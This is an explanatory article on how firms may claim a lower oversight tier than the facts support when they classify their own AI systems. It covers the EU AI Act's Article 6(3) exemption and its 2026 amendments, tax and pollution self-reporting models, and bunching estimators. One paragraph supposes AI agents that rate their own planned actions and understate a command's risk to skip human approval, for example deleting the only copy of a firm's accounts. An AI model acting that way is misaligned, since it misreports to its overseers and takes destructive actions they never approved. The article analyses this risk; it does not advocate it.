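# Strategic underreporting when deployers or AI agents assign their own oversight tier

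## How AI oversight tiers are assigned and what counts as underreporting

Many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) sort systems into oversight tiers by risk and attach heavier duties to the riskier ones. A tier sets how much checking, documentation or human approval is required for an AI system or for a single action it takes. Often the company or agency behind the system, rather than an outside body, decides which tier applies. This is called self-classification, and it resembles a tax return, where taxpayers report their own income. Strategic underreporting means choosing a lower tier than the facts support because it is cheaper to comply with.

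It is hard to say how common underreporting is with AI, because self-assigned oversight tiers are so new. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest such law, lets developers choose their own tier, but the duties they could avoid by choosing a lower one don't start until December 2027. US federal agencies already decide which of their own AI uses count as "high-impact". Much of the remaining evidence has to come from older fields where firms report on themselves.

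### Why regulators use tiers and let the regulated party choose

Most AI systems need little regulation. According to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, the law has four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and most systems pose limited to no risk. Without tiers, a spam filter would require the same paperwork as a program that marks school exams.

The developer is the obvious candidate to assign each system's tier, because it knows what the system does, what data it uses and what customers buy it for. An official would have to ask the developer for this information anyway. There are also so many systems that an authority would need a very large staff to approve every CV filter and credit model before sale, or it would hold up the market. EU countries have been slow to set up even the bodies that check systems after sale. The European Parliament and Council's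 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, gives that delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The Act requires advance permission for one use, live facial recognition by police to identify people in public. Police need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. Such cases are presumably few enough for someone to review each one.

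### How the EU AI Act assigns the high-risk tier

The provider decides an AI system's oversight tier. The provider is the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, mostly inherits the provider's decision. An employer that builds its own hiring tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The steps below follow the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole text.

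The provider starts with Article 6(2), under which a system is high-risk if it appears in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area only certain uses count. For employment they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. (A separate route, Article 6(1), catches safety components of products such as medical devices, and the exemption described below is not open to them.)

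At this stage, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore classifies its system based largely on texts it wrote itself.

A system that does fall under Annex III can still escape. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider may rely on any one of four conditions:

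- (a) the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- (b) it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- (c) it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- (d) it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work.

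The wording leaves open whether a provider must show low risk as well as meet one of the four conditions. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission answers that there is no separate risk test, but that providers must read the conditions narrowly and in light of the general idea that the system should not materially influence the decision. The Act therefore defines this boundary by describing tasks, and a word like "preparatory" is easier to dispute than the numbers the Act uses elsewhere, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

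Article 6(4) requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasons before the system goes on the market or into service. The Commission expects this assessment to cover the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why there is no profiling. Nobody reviews the assessment at that point, but the provider keeps it and hands it over if a national authority asks. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database under Article 49(2).

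The exemption carries only those two duties. A high-risk provider needs a risk management system, controls on training data, technical documentation, provision for human oversight, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, and its customers take on duties too. Total cost therefore jumps at the high-risk threshold, a jump that economists call a notch.

Articles 6(4) and 49(2) apply to a provider that thinks its system falls under Annex III but is exempt. A provider that decides its system was never in Annex III has nothing to document under Article 6(4) and nothing to register. Some of the boldest low classifications could therefore leave no record, and a count of database entries would cover only providers that accepted that their systems fell under Annex III.

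### Checks and fines

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) evaluates a system itself if it has sufficient reason to doubt an exemption. If it finds the system high-risk, it can order the provider to comply with the full set of duties and to take corrective action. It can also fine the provider under Article 99 if, as the European Commission puts it, the provider misclassified the system in order to circumvent the requirements. If the authority can show that the classification was wrong but not that the provider intended to circumvent the requirements, it can order the provider to comply and fine it only if it ignores the order.

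The maximum fine for breaching a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended that rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million for breaching its high-risk duties, down from €15 million.

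Enforcement is stricter for some of the largest companies. The amended Act gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and of systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can enter premises, demand access to a system, order a company to retain data, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These companies can be fined on the €15 million or 3% scale for any breach of the Act, including breaches that Article 99(4) does not list. A missing Article 6(4) assessment would seem to qualify, even without proof of motive.

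This process begins when an authority has some reason to investigate. The Act sets no rate of random inspection for exempted systems, so the chance of detecting a wrong classification will depend on national budgets and on what the database shows.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish database registration for exempted systems and keep only the internal assessment. The Parliament and the Council restored registration in a shorter form.

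| | Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment by the provider | Required | Required | Required |
| Registration of exempted systems | Required | Abolished | Required, with fewer details |
| Annex III duties start | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
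| Duties for AI in regulated products start | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators explain in a recital that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but that its content should be more proportionate. They therefore shortened section B of Annex VIII, which lists what a provider must enter. Providers no longer have to list the member states where the system is on offer or summarise the grounds for regarding it as not high-risk. The entry still gives the system's purpose and the condition that the provider relies on. A journalist or a rival firm will be able to see that a vendor claims condition (d), but not why, and only an authority can ask for the reasoning. The summary was probably the most useful part of the form for outsiders trying to spot weak claims.

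The legislators also postponed Article 6 of the Act, so no one has to document an exemption until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the high-risk rules, and their vendors can put off classifying them, unless the design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

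The delay was partly because the technical standards did not exist. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, shows that as of October 2026 one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

### The draft guidelines

The Commission was due to publish guidelines on Article 6 for providers by 2 February 2026 but did not release a draft until 19 May. The delay helped speed the amendments through, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the consultation was extended to 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's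 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national inspectors will probably start from them.

Under the European Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's tier, and neither does splitting the system into harmless-looking modules. The Commission would assess the modules as one system, and would do the same for AI agents that work together through linked actions. A provider also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples and product positioning promote them. The Commission wants any limits on use to appear clearly and consistently across all the material. These interpretations of the law are in draft, and no court has tested them.

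### Four ways to end up in the lower tier

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that reads the CVs sent in for a vacancy, scores each applicant for fit and shows the recruiter a ranked list. This is close to the European Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system. The recruiter can ignore the ranking, but that doesn't make the program exempt, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The company could still have come to treat it as exempt in four different ways.

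**Misreporting** is making a false statement of fact to get a lower tier. For example, the company writes in its assessment that the program produces no scores, when it does. Anyone with access to the software can show that this is false.

**Relabelling** is describing an unchanged system in words that fit a lower tier. The program still ranks applicants, but the company now describes this as "organising applications" and claims the exemption for preparatory tasks. Perhaps no sentence in the file is false, and the dispute is over what the words cover. The Commission partly addresses this in its draft guidelines, where it takes the view that a tool that attaches a score or ranking does more than a narrow procedural task, and that one that produces a specific evaluation of the case does more than preparation. The file may also contradict the company's sales brochure.

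A **real response** is a change to the system or the business that moves the system into the lower tier. For example, the company removes the scoring and ranking, so the system only extracts degrees, dates and job titles from the CVs and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission lists a nearly identical product as exempt.

**Honest error** is choosing the wrong tier through misunderstanding, not to save costs. The company keeps the ranking and believes the program is preparatory because a person always makes the final choice. The phrase "preparatory task" makes this an easy mistake, and there was no official guidance to correct it until May 2026. Even the Commission makes an error in the draft, where it calls the searchable CV database a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d).

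Misreporting and relabelling are the only cases that can be strategic underreporting, and only when the lower cost is the reason. All four companies might make the same entry in the EU database, with the same area, condition and tier, so researchers need the software, its history or some evidence of motive to tell them apart. An authority that wants to fine a provider for misclassification has a similar problem, because it must show that the provider did it to circumvent the rules.

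The four can also be hard to tell apart. In two of the Commission's own hiring examples, a recruiter enters a requirement and sees some people and not others. The first, a searchable database of CVs, is exempt. The second, a sourcing tool that takes criteria such as years of experience and returns a shortlist of matching profiles, is high-risk. The sourcing tool differs in that it also searches social media and job boards and draws up the shortlist itself, but a routine software update could turn a database with a good search function into a high-risk system. If the company failed to notice, it would be hard to say whether this was honest error or relabelling.

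A real change to the system may be what legislators hoped for. If a company drops the ranking feature because it is not worth the cost of supervising, applicants face one less automated judgement and the law has worked. A system that sits just below a threshold is therefore not proof of gaming. It can still create a problem if an employer connects the slimmed-down database to its own scoring tool. Under Article 25, the employer may then count as the provider and have to classify the system itself. That would move the risk to a party that has less expertise and that inspectors may watch less closely.

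Many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) as a potential escape from high-risk status, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. This is the lawyers' impression, unsupported by a count, and some of those organisations may deserve the exemption. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) found little documented avoidance of the Act so far, but the high-risk duties had not begun to apply, so the finding is weak evidence of what providers will do once those duties apply.

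AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software or in the world, sometimes classify the risk of their own individual actions. A person cannot approve every command that an agent runs, so some designs have the agent rate each planned action first. The agent waits for a human if it rates the action as high-risk and proceeds if it rates it as low-risk. An agent tidying up a company's files might rate a deletion as routine and carry it out, although the folder held the only copy of the accounts. As under the Act, the one assigning the rating has the details, there are too many cases to check, and a low rating is the quick way to finish. The same four distinctions also apply: the agent may misstate what a command does, describe it in milder terms, switch to a safer command or misjudge it. A wrong rating can have consequences within seconds, before an inspector could intervene.

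## What incentive theory predicts about self-assigned tiers

Economists have studied self-reporting for over fifty years, mostly in tax and pollution law, and they usually begin with a comparison of costs. Applied to oversight tiers, a firm gains from choosing too low a tier when

S > p × F + D

Here S is the compliance cost the firm saves, p is the chance that an authority detects and punishes the underreporting, F is what the firm then pays, and D is the cost of disguise, such as legal fees for a plausible assessment.

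In a hypothetical example, a company saves €30,000 by calling its high-risk hiring tool exempt. The penalty is €1 million, the chance of detection is 1%, and disguise costs nothing. The expected penalty is €10,000, so the company gains €20,000 on average. Underreporting is profitable until the chance of detection reaches 3%, where the expected penalty equals the saving. If disguise cost €5,000, that threshold would fall to 2.5%.

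The chance of punishment can be far lower than the rate of inspection. If an authority examines one exempt system in ten, its inspectors recognise half of the wrong classifications, and in a fifth of those cases they can prove the intent that the AI Act requires for a misclassification fine, then p is only 1%.

Fines also have ceilings, and the Act's are lower for smaller firms. If the company's maximum fine were €300,000, the chance of detection would have to reach 10% to deter it. A firm's wealth sets another limit, because nobody can collect more than the firm has. Large US companies have exploited this by moving their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, according to *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on pollution enforcement.

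### The tax evasion model behind the condition

The condition goes back to a 1972 paper on income tax by the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. A taxpayer with true income W leaves an amount e off the return. The tax rate is t, and a taxpayer who is caught pays a higher rate θ on e. If the authority doesn't notice, the taxpayer keeps (1 − t)W + te. If it does, the taxpayer keeps (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e. The taxpayer chooses e to maximize expected utility.

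Hiding the first euro gains t with probability 1 − p and loses θ − t with probability p, so the average gain is (1 − p)t − p(θ − t), or t − pθ. The taxpayer hides something whenever t is greater than pθ, and dislike of risk affects only how much. A provider, by contrast, can't underreport by a tenth of a tier, so it has to take the whole risk or none. A cautious firm that a fine could ruin may therefore stay honest even where underreporting would benefit it on average.

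Taken literally, the model predicts that almost everyone cheats. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half, and tax offices audit far fewer than one return in ten. In his 2010 lecture *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo gave several reasons why people evade less than the model predicts. People act on the chance of detection they perceive, which surveys suggest is often much higher than the real one. Employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who hides them is almost certain to be caught. Some people also have a conscience, which Sandmo added to the model as a further deterrent. Like D in the tier condition, it can stop someone from cheating even when the money alone would favour it.

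### Harrington's puzzle

Firms under US pollution law also seemed to comply more often than the expected penalties would predict. The economist Winston Harrington drew attention to this in 1988, and *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) breaks the puzzle into three facts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it observed, the violators it did pursue could expect to pay little compared with the cost of compliance, and firms still complied a significant part of the time. Heyes reports that Connecticut officials issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. Those penalties averaged $221, or less than $6 per violation when spread across all known violations.

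Harrington's explanation was that a firm deals with its regulator repeatedly, and the regulator can treat it according to its record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, assigned numbers to his model. Inspectors visit firms in a "good" group with a probability of 20%, fine violators 50, and move them to a "bad" group, where the chance of inspection is 50% and the fine is 300. Complying costs 200 per period. A firm in the bad group that considered only the current period would violate, because the expected fine is 150. But if inspectors find it complying, it has a 90% chance of returning to the good group, where it can violate at an expected fine of 10.

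With future costs discounted by 10% per period, a firm that starts in the bad group and never complies has a total cost of 1,500. If it complies in the bad group and violates only in the good group, the total is about 877. Economists call this effect leverage, since the prospect of gentler treatment adds to the incentive created by a weak fine. The firm would still comply only while in the bad group, which is about 31% of the time.

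Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who earned real money from their choices. Under the experiment's settings, a perfectly calculating player would never comply in the good group and always comply in the bad one. The students complied 11% of the time in the good group and 63% in the bad one, so they responded to the incentive in the predicted direction, but much less sharply.

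An AI authority could use leverage by putting a provider on a watch list after overturning one of its exemptions, and removing it only after it passes an inspection. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a cheaper variant, in which firms enter the watched group at random and leave only by passing an inspection. Either scheme would be hard to tune for AI, because providers differ a great deal and know their own compliance costs far better than an authority does. Harrington assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their costs, and Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result does not necessarily hold without those assumptions.

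Heyes and Rickman's model offers another explanation of the puzzle, in which the regulator tolerates violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Suppose compliance costs 15 in each of two areas and the maximum fine is 10 per area. Without a deal, a firm would rather pay both fines than comply in either area. But it would accept a deal to comply in one area and escape both fines, because 15 is less than the 20 it would otherwise pay.

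Compliance may also be lower than it appears. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) found in Norwegian records that minor violations were common where enforcement was lax, while serious ones were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. That is roughly what the simple theory predicts. Heyes also warns that US agencies classed a plant as compliant unless they had shown otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. A register of low-tier AI systems could be misleading in the same way if nobody tests its entries.

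### Rewards for coming forward

A regulator can also give a firm a reason to confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) presents a model in which a party that admits a harmful act pays a fixed sum r, while one that keeps quiet pays a larger sanction s with probability p. The party confesses if r is no more than p × s. Setting r equal to p × s leaves the incentive to commit the act unchanged, and the regulator no longer has to inspect those who have confessed.

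For the company with the hiring tool, r would be €10,000. That wouldn't have stopped it from underreporting, since €10,000 is less than the €30,000 it saves. The benefit is indirect, because the authority can use the inspections this frees up to catch those who stay silent. A provider that confesses would presumably also have to comply from then on, so the charge might have to be even lower to persuade it to confess.

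Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, object that such discounts can do harm where deterrence is already weak. A company that can count on a reduced penalty for reporting itself may find misconduct more profitable. Kaplow and Shavell worried instead that discounts in practice were often too small to get anyone to report. Kaplow and Shavell's formula allows for both problems because it sets the discount according to the chance of detection. But an authority in its first years of enforcing AI tiers will know little about that chance.

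Kaplow and Shavell also worked out whom to inspect when parties can declare different levels of harm. The chance of inspection should be highest for those who declare none, and it should fall to zero for those who declare the most, since nobody gains by falsely declaring the worst. Their formula for the chance of inspecting a given declaration is

p = (r_max − r) / (s − r)

where r is now the charge that goes with that declaration, r_max is the highest such charge and s is the largest possible sanction. Treat compliance costs as the charges, and suppose that three tiers cost nothing, €15,000 and €30,000, with a maximum sanction of €1 million. The authority should then check 3% of the lowest tier, about 1.5% of the middle one and none of the highest. Regulators are often tempted to do the reverse and concentrate on systems that their providers have already declared risky. That makes sense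 for checking whether those systems are safe, but it does nothing to deter underreporting.

### Why an unchecked lenient class becomes a loophole

*Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, November 2026) models a firm that can misreport its profit and also its class, such as its size or whether its spending counts as research. The tax authority uses the class to decide whom to audit. It can do an expensive audit of a firm's profit or a cheaper check of its class. If the check finds a discrepancy, the authority audits the profit too.

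Within each class, the authority chooses a cutoff and randomly audits reports below it, often enough that firms don't gain by hiding profit. If the penalty is twice the evaded tax, it has to audit half of those reports. It doesn't audit reports at or above the cutoff. Firms that earn less than the cutoff report their true profit, and firms that earn more all report exactly the cutoff.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cutoff is 50 for ordinary firms and 20 for research firms. An ordinary firm with a profit of 100 reports 50. If it calls itself a research firm, it can report 20 and hide another 30 at no risk. Every ordinary firm with a profit above 20 has a reason to do this, so the research class fills up with ordinary firms.

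The optimal policy closes the gap with what Hämäläinen and colleagues call a global verification frontier, the highest cutoff in any class. Every report below it must be subject to either a profit audit or a class check. In the example, the authority audits the profits of research firms that report less than 20 and verifies the class of those that report between 20 and 50. It doesn't check every such report, but the chance of a check must be high enough for each one to make lying unprofitable. The authority can exempt a class from profit audits altogether only if it verifies that the class's members belong there.

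Verifying classes is expensive because many firms report profits at the cutoff. A research firm with a profit of 500 also reports 20, so the authority has to verify its class too. Hämäläinen and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example in which three classes are equally common and checking a class costs 3% as much as auditing a profit.

| How the authority uses the class data | Unpaid tax per firm, in the model's units | As a share of tax due |
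|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.151 | 68% |
| Uses them, and all firms are truthful | 0.140 | 63% |
| Uses them and verifies them | 0.148 | 67% |
| Uses them without verifying them | 0.186 | 84% |

The shares follow from the model's average profit and its 25% tax rate. They are much too high for a real tax system, because the illustration gives the authority a very small budget. The order of the rows is more reliable, since Hämäläinen and colleagues prove it for the model in general, though some gaps can shrink to zero. Unverified classes leave about 23% more tax unpaid than having no classes. Verifying the classes makes them useful again, but the effort uses up two thirds of the benefit that truthful data would have brought.

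The model fits AI tiers only loosely. Firms in the model misstate their class only to hide profit, whereas an AI provider saves money directly by claiming the lower tier, so its motive is if anything stronger. A tax authority can also check a firm's class with little work by comparing its tax return with bank records and suppliers' invoices, but deciding whether a hiring tool is "preparatory" takes a person who understands the tool.

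### Rules for designing tiers

Incentive theory supports random checks of systems in the lowest tier. If the authority checks only when it suspects a problem, as under the AI Act, a firm that underreports carefully is almost safe, whereas random checks put every firm at some risk. In the opening example, the authority needs a 3% chance of detection. With 1,000 exempt systems, that means 30 checks a year if a check always exposes a wrong tier, or 60 if it does so only half the time.

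Firms may respond by becoming harder to inspect. Heyes describes factories that set up spotless dummy areas for inspectors to find, or buy surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. In his model, firms use such tricks more when inspections are more frequent and less when they are more thorough, so he recommends fewer but more thorough inspections. An AI provider might produce immaculate documents, and an inspector who only read them would learn little. Running the software on real CVs would reveal more, but each check would cost much more.

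Legislators could also make duties rise gradually. If duties costing €30,000 begin at a single threshold, a firm just above it can save the whole sum by slightly misdescribing its system. With two steps of €15,000, underreporting by one step saves half as much, and a detection rate of about 1.5% is enough to deter it. A firm could still underreport by both steps, but it would have to misdescribe its system more drastically, which is presumably easier to detect.

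However, every extra tier adds a boundary to enforce. In the illustration by Hämäläinen and colleagues, the authority would set three different cutoffs if firms were truthful. When firms can lie, the best policy gives two of the three classes the same cutoff, because keeping them apart isn't worth the cost of verification. More boundaries would probably also lead to more honest errors. An authority may be able to enforce only a few tiers with modest steps between them.

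When the high tier is the default and whoever claims a lower one must justify it, a provider that files no claim has to carry out the full duties. The AI Act's documented exemption only partly imposes this burden of proof, because the provider judges its own claim. A full burden of proof would require someone else to review the claim and have the power to reject it.

Most AI systems pose little risk, so most of those claims would be correct and the authority would spend its time approving them. Kaplow and Shavell show how easily the cost of processing reports can cancel the savings from self-reporting. In their model, each report saves the authority p × c, where p is the probability of an inspection and c is its cost, but adds (1 − p) × d, where d is the cost of processing a report. If an inspection costs €5,000 and the authority would have inspected 1% of firms, self-reporting saves money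 only if each report costs less than about €50 to process. They give this as one reason drivers don't report their own illegal left turns. For AI, a high default seems easiest to defend in areas where there are few systems and the possible harm is serious.

The remaining option is to have someone other than the regulated party assign the tier. Wage tax works well, according to Sandmo, because employers report the income and workers know they do. A customer, an insurer or an independent assessor could similarly assign an AI system's tier. But an employer already knows what it paid, while an assessor has to learn about the system from the provider and then make a judgement. If the provider also chooses and pays the assessor, strict assessors may lose business to lenient ones. Customers may also prefer a low tier, because a high one brings them duties of their own. Even for wages, third-party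 reporting fails when both sides prefer not to report them, as with cash-in-hand work.

### When firms have little reason to underreport

Some firms gain from the stricter tier. If a hospital or a bank will buy only from vendors that have completed the full high-risk procedure, a vendor that calls itself exempt loses the sale, and this loss belongs on the right-hand side of the condition. In the opening example, losing a single contract worth €25,000 in profit would be enough to make honest classification more profitable. Small firms sometimes register for VAT before they have to for a similar reason. Heyes notes that pressure from employees, investors and customers can make it profitable to comply without any enforcement. Cason and Gangadharan add that a firm may comply to encourage stricter standards for its whole industry, which would raise its rivals' costs.

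The saving may also be small. A medical software company that already keeps technical files and a quality system for other regulators would avoid little extra work by underreporting. Where inspectors make mistakes, firms with low compliance costs may do more than the law requires to avoid a wrongful penalty. Some AI providers could choose the high tier for that reason when the law's wording is unclear. Underreporting is therefore likely to be concentrated among firms that have high compliance costs, customers who don't ask about the tier, and a system that is easy to redescribe.

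The theory can't predict what share of firms will comply, because that depends on how much each firm saves by underreporting, which only the firms know. Suppose an authority doubles the chance of detection from 1% to 2%, which raises the expected penalty in the example from €10,000 to €20,000. If every provider saves between €30,000 and €50,000 by underreporting, it still saves them money and the change has no effect. If they all save between €12,000 and €18,000, every firm that weighs its savings against the expected penalty switches to the right tier. Estimates of deterrence also have to account for what firms believe about the chance of detection, and for firms that report honestly whatever the odds.

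A stricter standard can reduce violations or increase them, depending on the firm's other options. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Joseph Kambhu in which firms can pay lawyers to reduce their fines. In that model, a stricter standard makes lawyers a better investment, and firms that were already breaking the rule end up polluting more. If a regulator tightened the AI exemption, firms might likewise write better assessments without changing their systems. To find out whether firms underreport, and by how much, researchers have to look at what firms do when a threshold gives them a reason to underreport.

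## How bunching estimators measure avoidance of a threshold

Suppose a duty starts at 50 employees, and some firms avoid it by staying small or by reporting that they are. A chart of firms by reported size will then show more firms than expected with 48 or 49 employees and fewer than expected with 50 or 51. Economists call this pattern bunching. A bunching estimator uses the excess of firms just below the threshold to estimate how many firms avoid the duty and how much they reduce their actual or reported size to do so. Researchers need only the reported sizes, not an audit of any firm.

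The method comes from research on income tax, where thresholds take two forms. At a kink, the tax rate rises only on income above the threshold, so earning one euro over it adds a few cents to the bill. At a notch, the whole bill jumps, so one extra euro of income can add thousands of euros to it. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) developed the estimator for kinks in the US income tax. *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) used Danish tax records to work out the usual way of fitting the comparison curve. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) extended the method to notches, using records from Pakistan. Most regulatory duties, including those of the AI Act's high-risk tier, create notches.

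### From a pile of cases to a distance

The researcher starts with the running variable, the quantity that decides on which side of the threshold a case falls, and sorts the cases into narrow bins. Let c_j be the number of cases in bin j. Avoidance distorts the bins near the threshold, so the researcher leaves out a window there and fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the rest. The curve runs on through the window and gives ĉ_j, the number of cases that each bin would hold if the threshold did not exist. This is the counterfactual distribution. The excess mass B is the difference between the actual and the counterfactual counts, added up over the bins in the window below the threshold:

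B = Σ (c_j − ĉ_j)

The normalised excess mass b compares B with the ordinary count in one bin:

b = B / (average ĉ_j in those bins)

Above a notch there is a shortage of firms, called the missing mass. Firms that moved below the threshold must have come from above it, so the shortage should equal the excess below. Researchers therefore start the window where the excess visibly begins and extend its upper edge until the two amounts match, as Alosa (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*.

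In an invented example, a duty applies to firms above a certain turnover, each bin is 1% of the threshold wide, and the curve predicts 100 firms per bin.

| Turnover relative to the threshold | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 4% below | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 4% to 3% below | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| 3% to 2% below | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| 2% to 1% below | 100 | 180 | +80 |
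| 1% below to the threshold | 100 | 250 | +150 |
| All five bins below | 500 | 800 | +300 |
| The six bins above | 600 | 300 | −300 |

So B is 300 and b is 3. To turn this into a distance, economists use the marginal mover, the firm that would have been largest among those that find it worthwhile to shrink to the threshold. If the threshold is z* and the marginal mover would otherwise have had size z* + Δz*, then in the simplest model every firm between those two sizes moves as well. B is the number of firms that would have been there:

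B = ∫ h₀(z) dz, from z* to z* + Δz*, which is roughly h₀(z*) × Δz*

Here h₀ is the counterfactual density, the number of firms per unit of size. At 100 firms per 1%, 300 firms fill an interval of 3%, so the marginal mover gave up about 3% of its size, which is b times the bin width. In the table, the missing firms come from a wider range because some firms will give up 6% and others almost nothing. Kleven and Waseem show that the 3% is then an average of how far firms are willing to move.

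A conspicuous spike at a threshold can come from a very small response. Chetty and colleagues sorted Danish wage earners into bins of 1,000 kroner around the point where the top tax rate begins and take-home pay from each further krone drops by about 30%. They left out 7,500 kroner on either side of that point and fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to the remaining bins. The spike is obvious on the chart, but b is only 0.81, meaning the marginal earner cut taxable income by about 810 kroner, or $135.

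### From a distance to a cost

Because the marginal mover is indifferent between the two sides of the threshold, researchers can estimate what complying with the duty costs it. Suppose the threshold in the example is a turnover of €10 million, and the marginal mover gives up €300,000 in sales to stay below it. If those sales would have earned 10 cents of profit per euro, it loses €30,000 in profit, so complying must cost it about the same.

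The last sales are probably less profitable than that, because a firm that can choose its size keeps growing until further sales are no longer worth the effort. Kleven and Waseem's model allows for this through the elasticity e, the percentage by which size grows when the firm keeps 1% more of each further euro. For small moves, their indifference condition reduces to roughly

cost of the duty = z* × (Δz*/z*)² / (2e)

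The duty in the example costs €9,000 if the elasticity is 0.5 and €45,000 if it is 0.1. Researchers can't estimate both the elasticity and the cost from a single pile. Alosa describes how the economists Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen dealt with this at the Finnish VAT threshold, where one reform changed the tax and a later one reduced the paperwork. They compared the piles under the three regimes and estimated a compliance cost of about €1,300. Allowing for that cost lowered their estimate of the elasticity from 0.55 to 0.016.

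These calculations work only if the firm really shrinks. A firm that just leaves €300,000 off a form loses no sales. Under the underreporting condition, it hides sales up to the point where its saving S equals p × F + D, the expected penalty plus the cost of disguise. The 3% then measures how much firms are willing to hide, and researchers can't convert it into a compliance cost unless they know p, F and D.

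### How much depends on the fitted curve

Small errors in the counterfactual curve can change the estimate substantially. If the true counterfactual in the example were 110 firms per bin, B would fall to 250 and b to 2.3. If it were 90, B would rise to 350 and b to 3.9. The choice of window also affects the estimate. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) applied Saez's method to US tax returns from the 1960s and got an elasticity of 0.088 with a window of $1,000 on each side of the threshold, but 0.390 with $4,000 on each side.

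Their main objection is that the equation for B has two unknowns, the distance Δz* and the density h₀ just above the threshold. Nobody can observe that density because the firms that would have been there have moved. In the example, 300 movers imply a distance of 3% if each bin above the threshold would have held 100 firms, 6% if it would have held 50, and 2% if it would have held 150. Blomquist and colleagues prove that at a kink, any positive elasticity fits the data for some perfectly smooth h₀. Fitting a polynomial gives a single answer only by assuming the shape of h₀. Defenders of the method reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval. But the length of the interval depends on the elasticity, so a researcher would already have to know the elasticity to tell whether the interval was short.

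Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, accept this for kinks but show that notches contain more information. If every firm responded perfectly, there would be an empty stretch above a notch. Researchers could then calculate the elasticity from the upper end of that gap, without assuming anything about the shape of h₀ or measuring the size of the pile. Real gaps are rarely empty. Kleven and Waseem found many taxpayers just above every notch they examined, so Blomquist and colleagues think the result has little practical use.

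Researchers can test how much the assumptions matter by limiting how steeply the hidden density may rise or fall and reporting the range of elasticities that remains. They can also use what they know about each taxpayer to predict where that person would have been without the threshold. For married, self-employed Americans, Saez's straight-line method gives an elasticity of 0.77. Bertanha and colleagues got 0.55 using data on taxpayers' characteristics, and a lower bound of 0.48 using a conservative limit on the slope. The response is substantial under all three approaches, but its size is uncertain.

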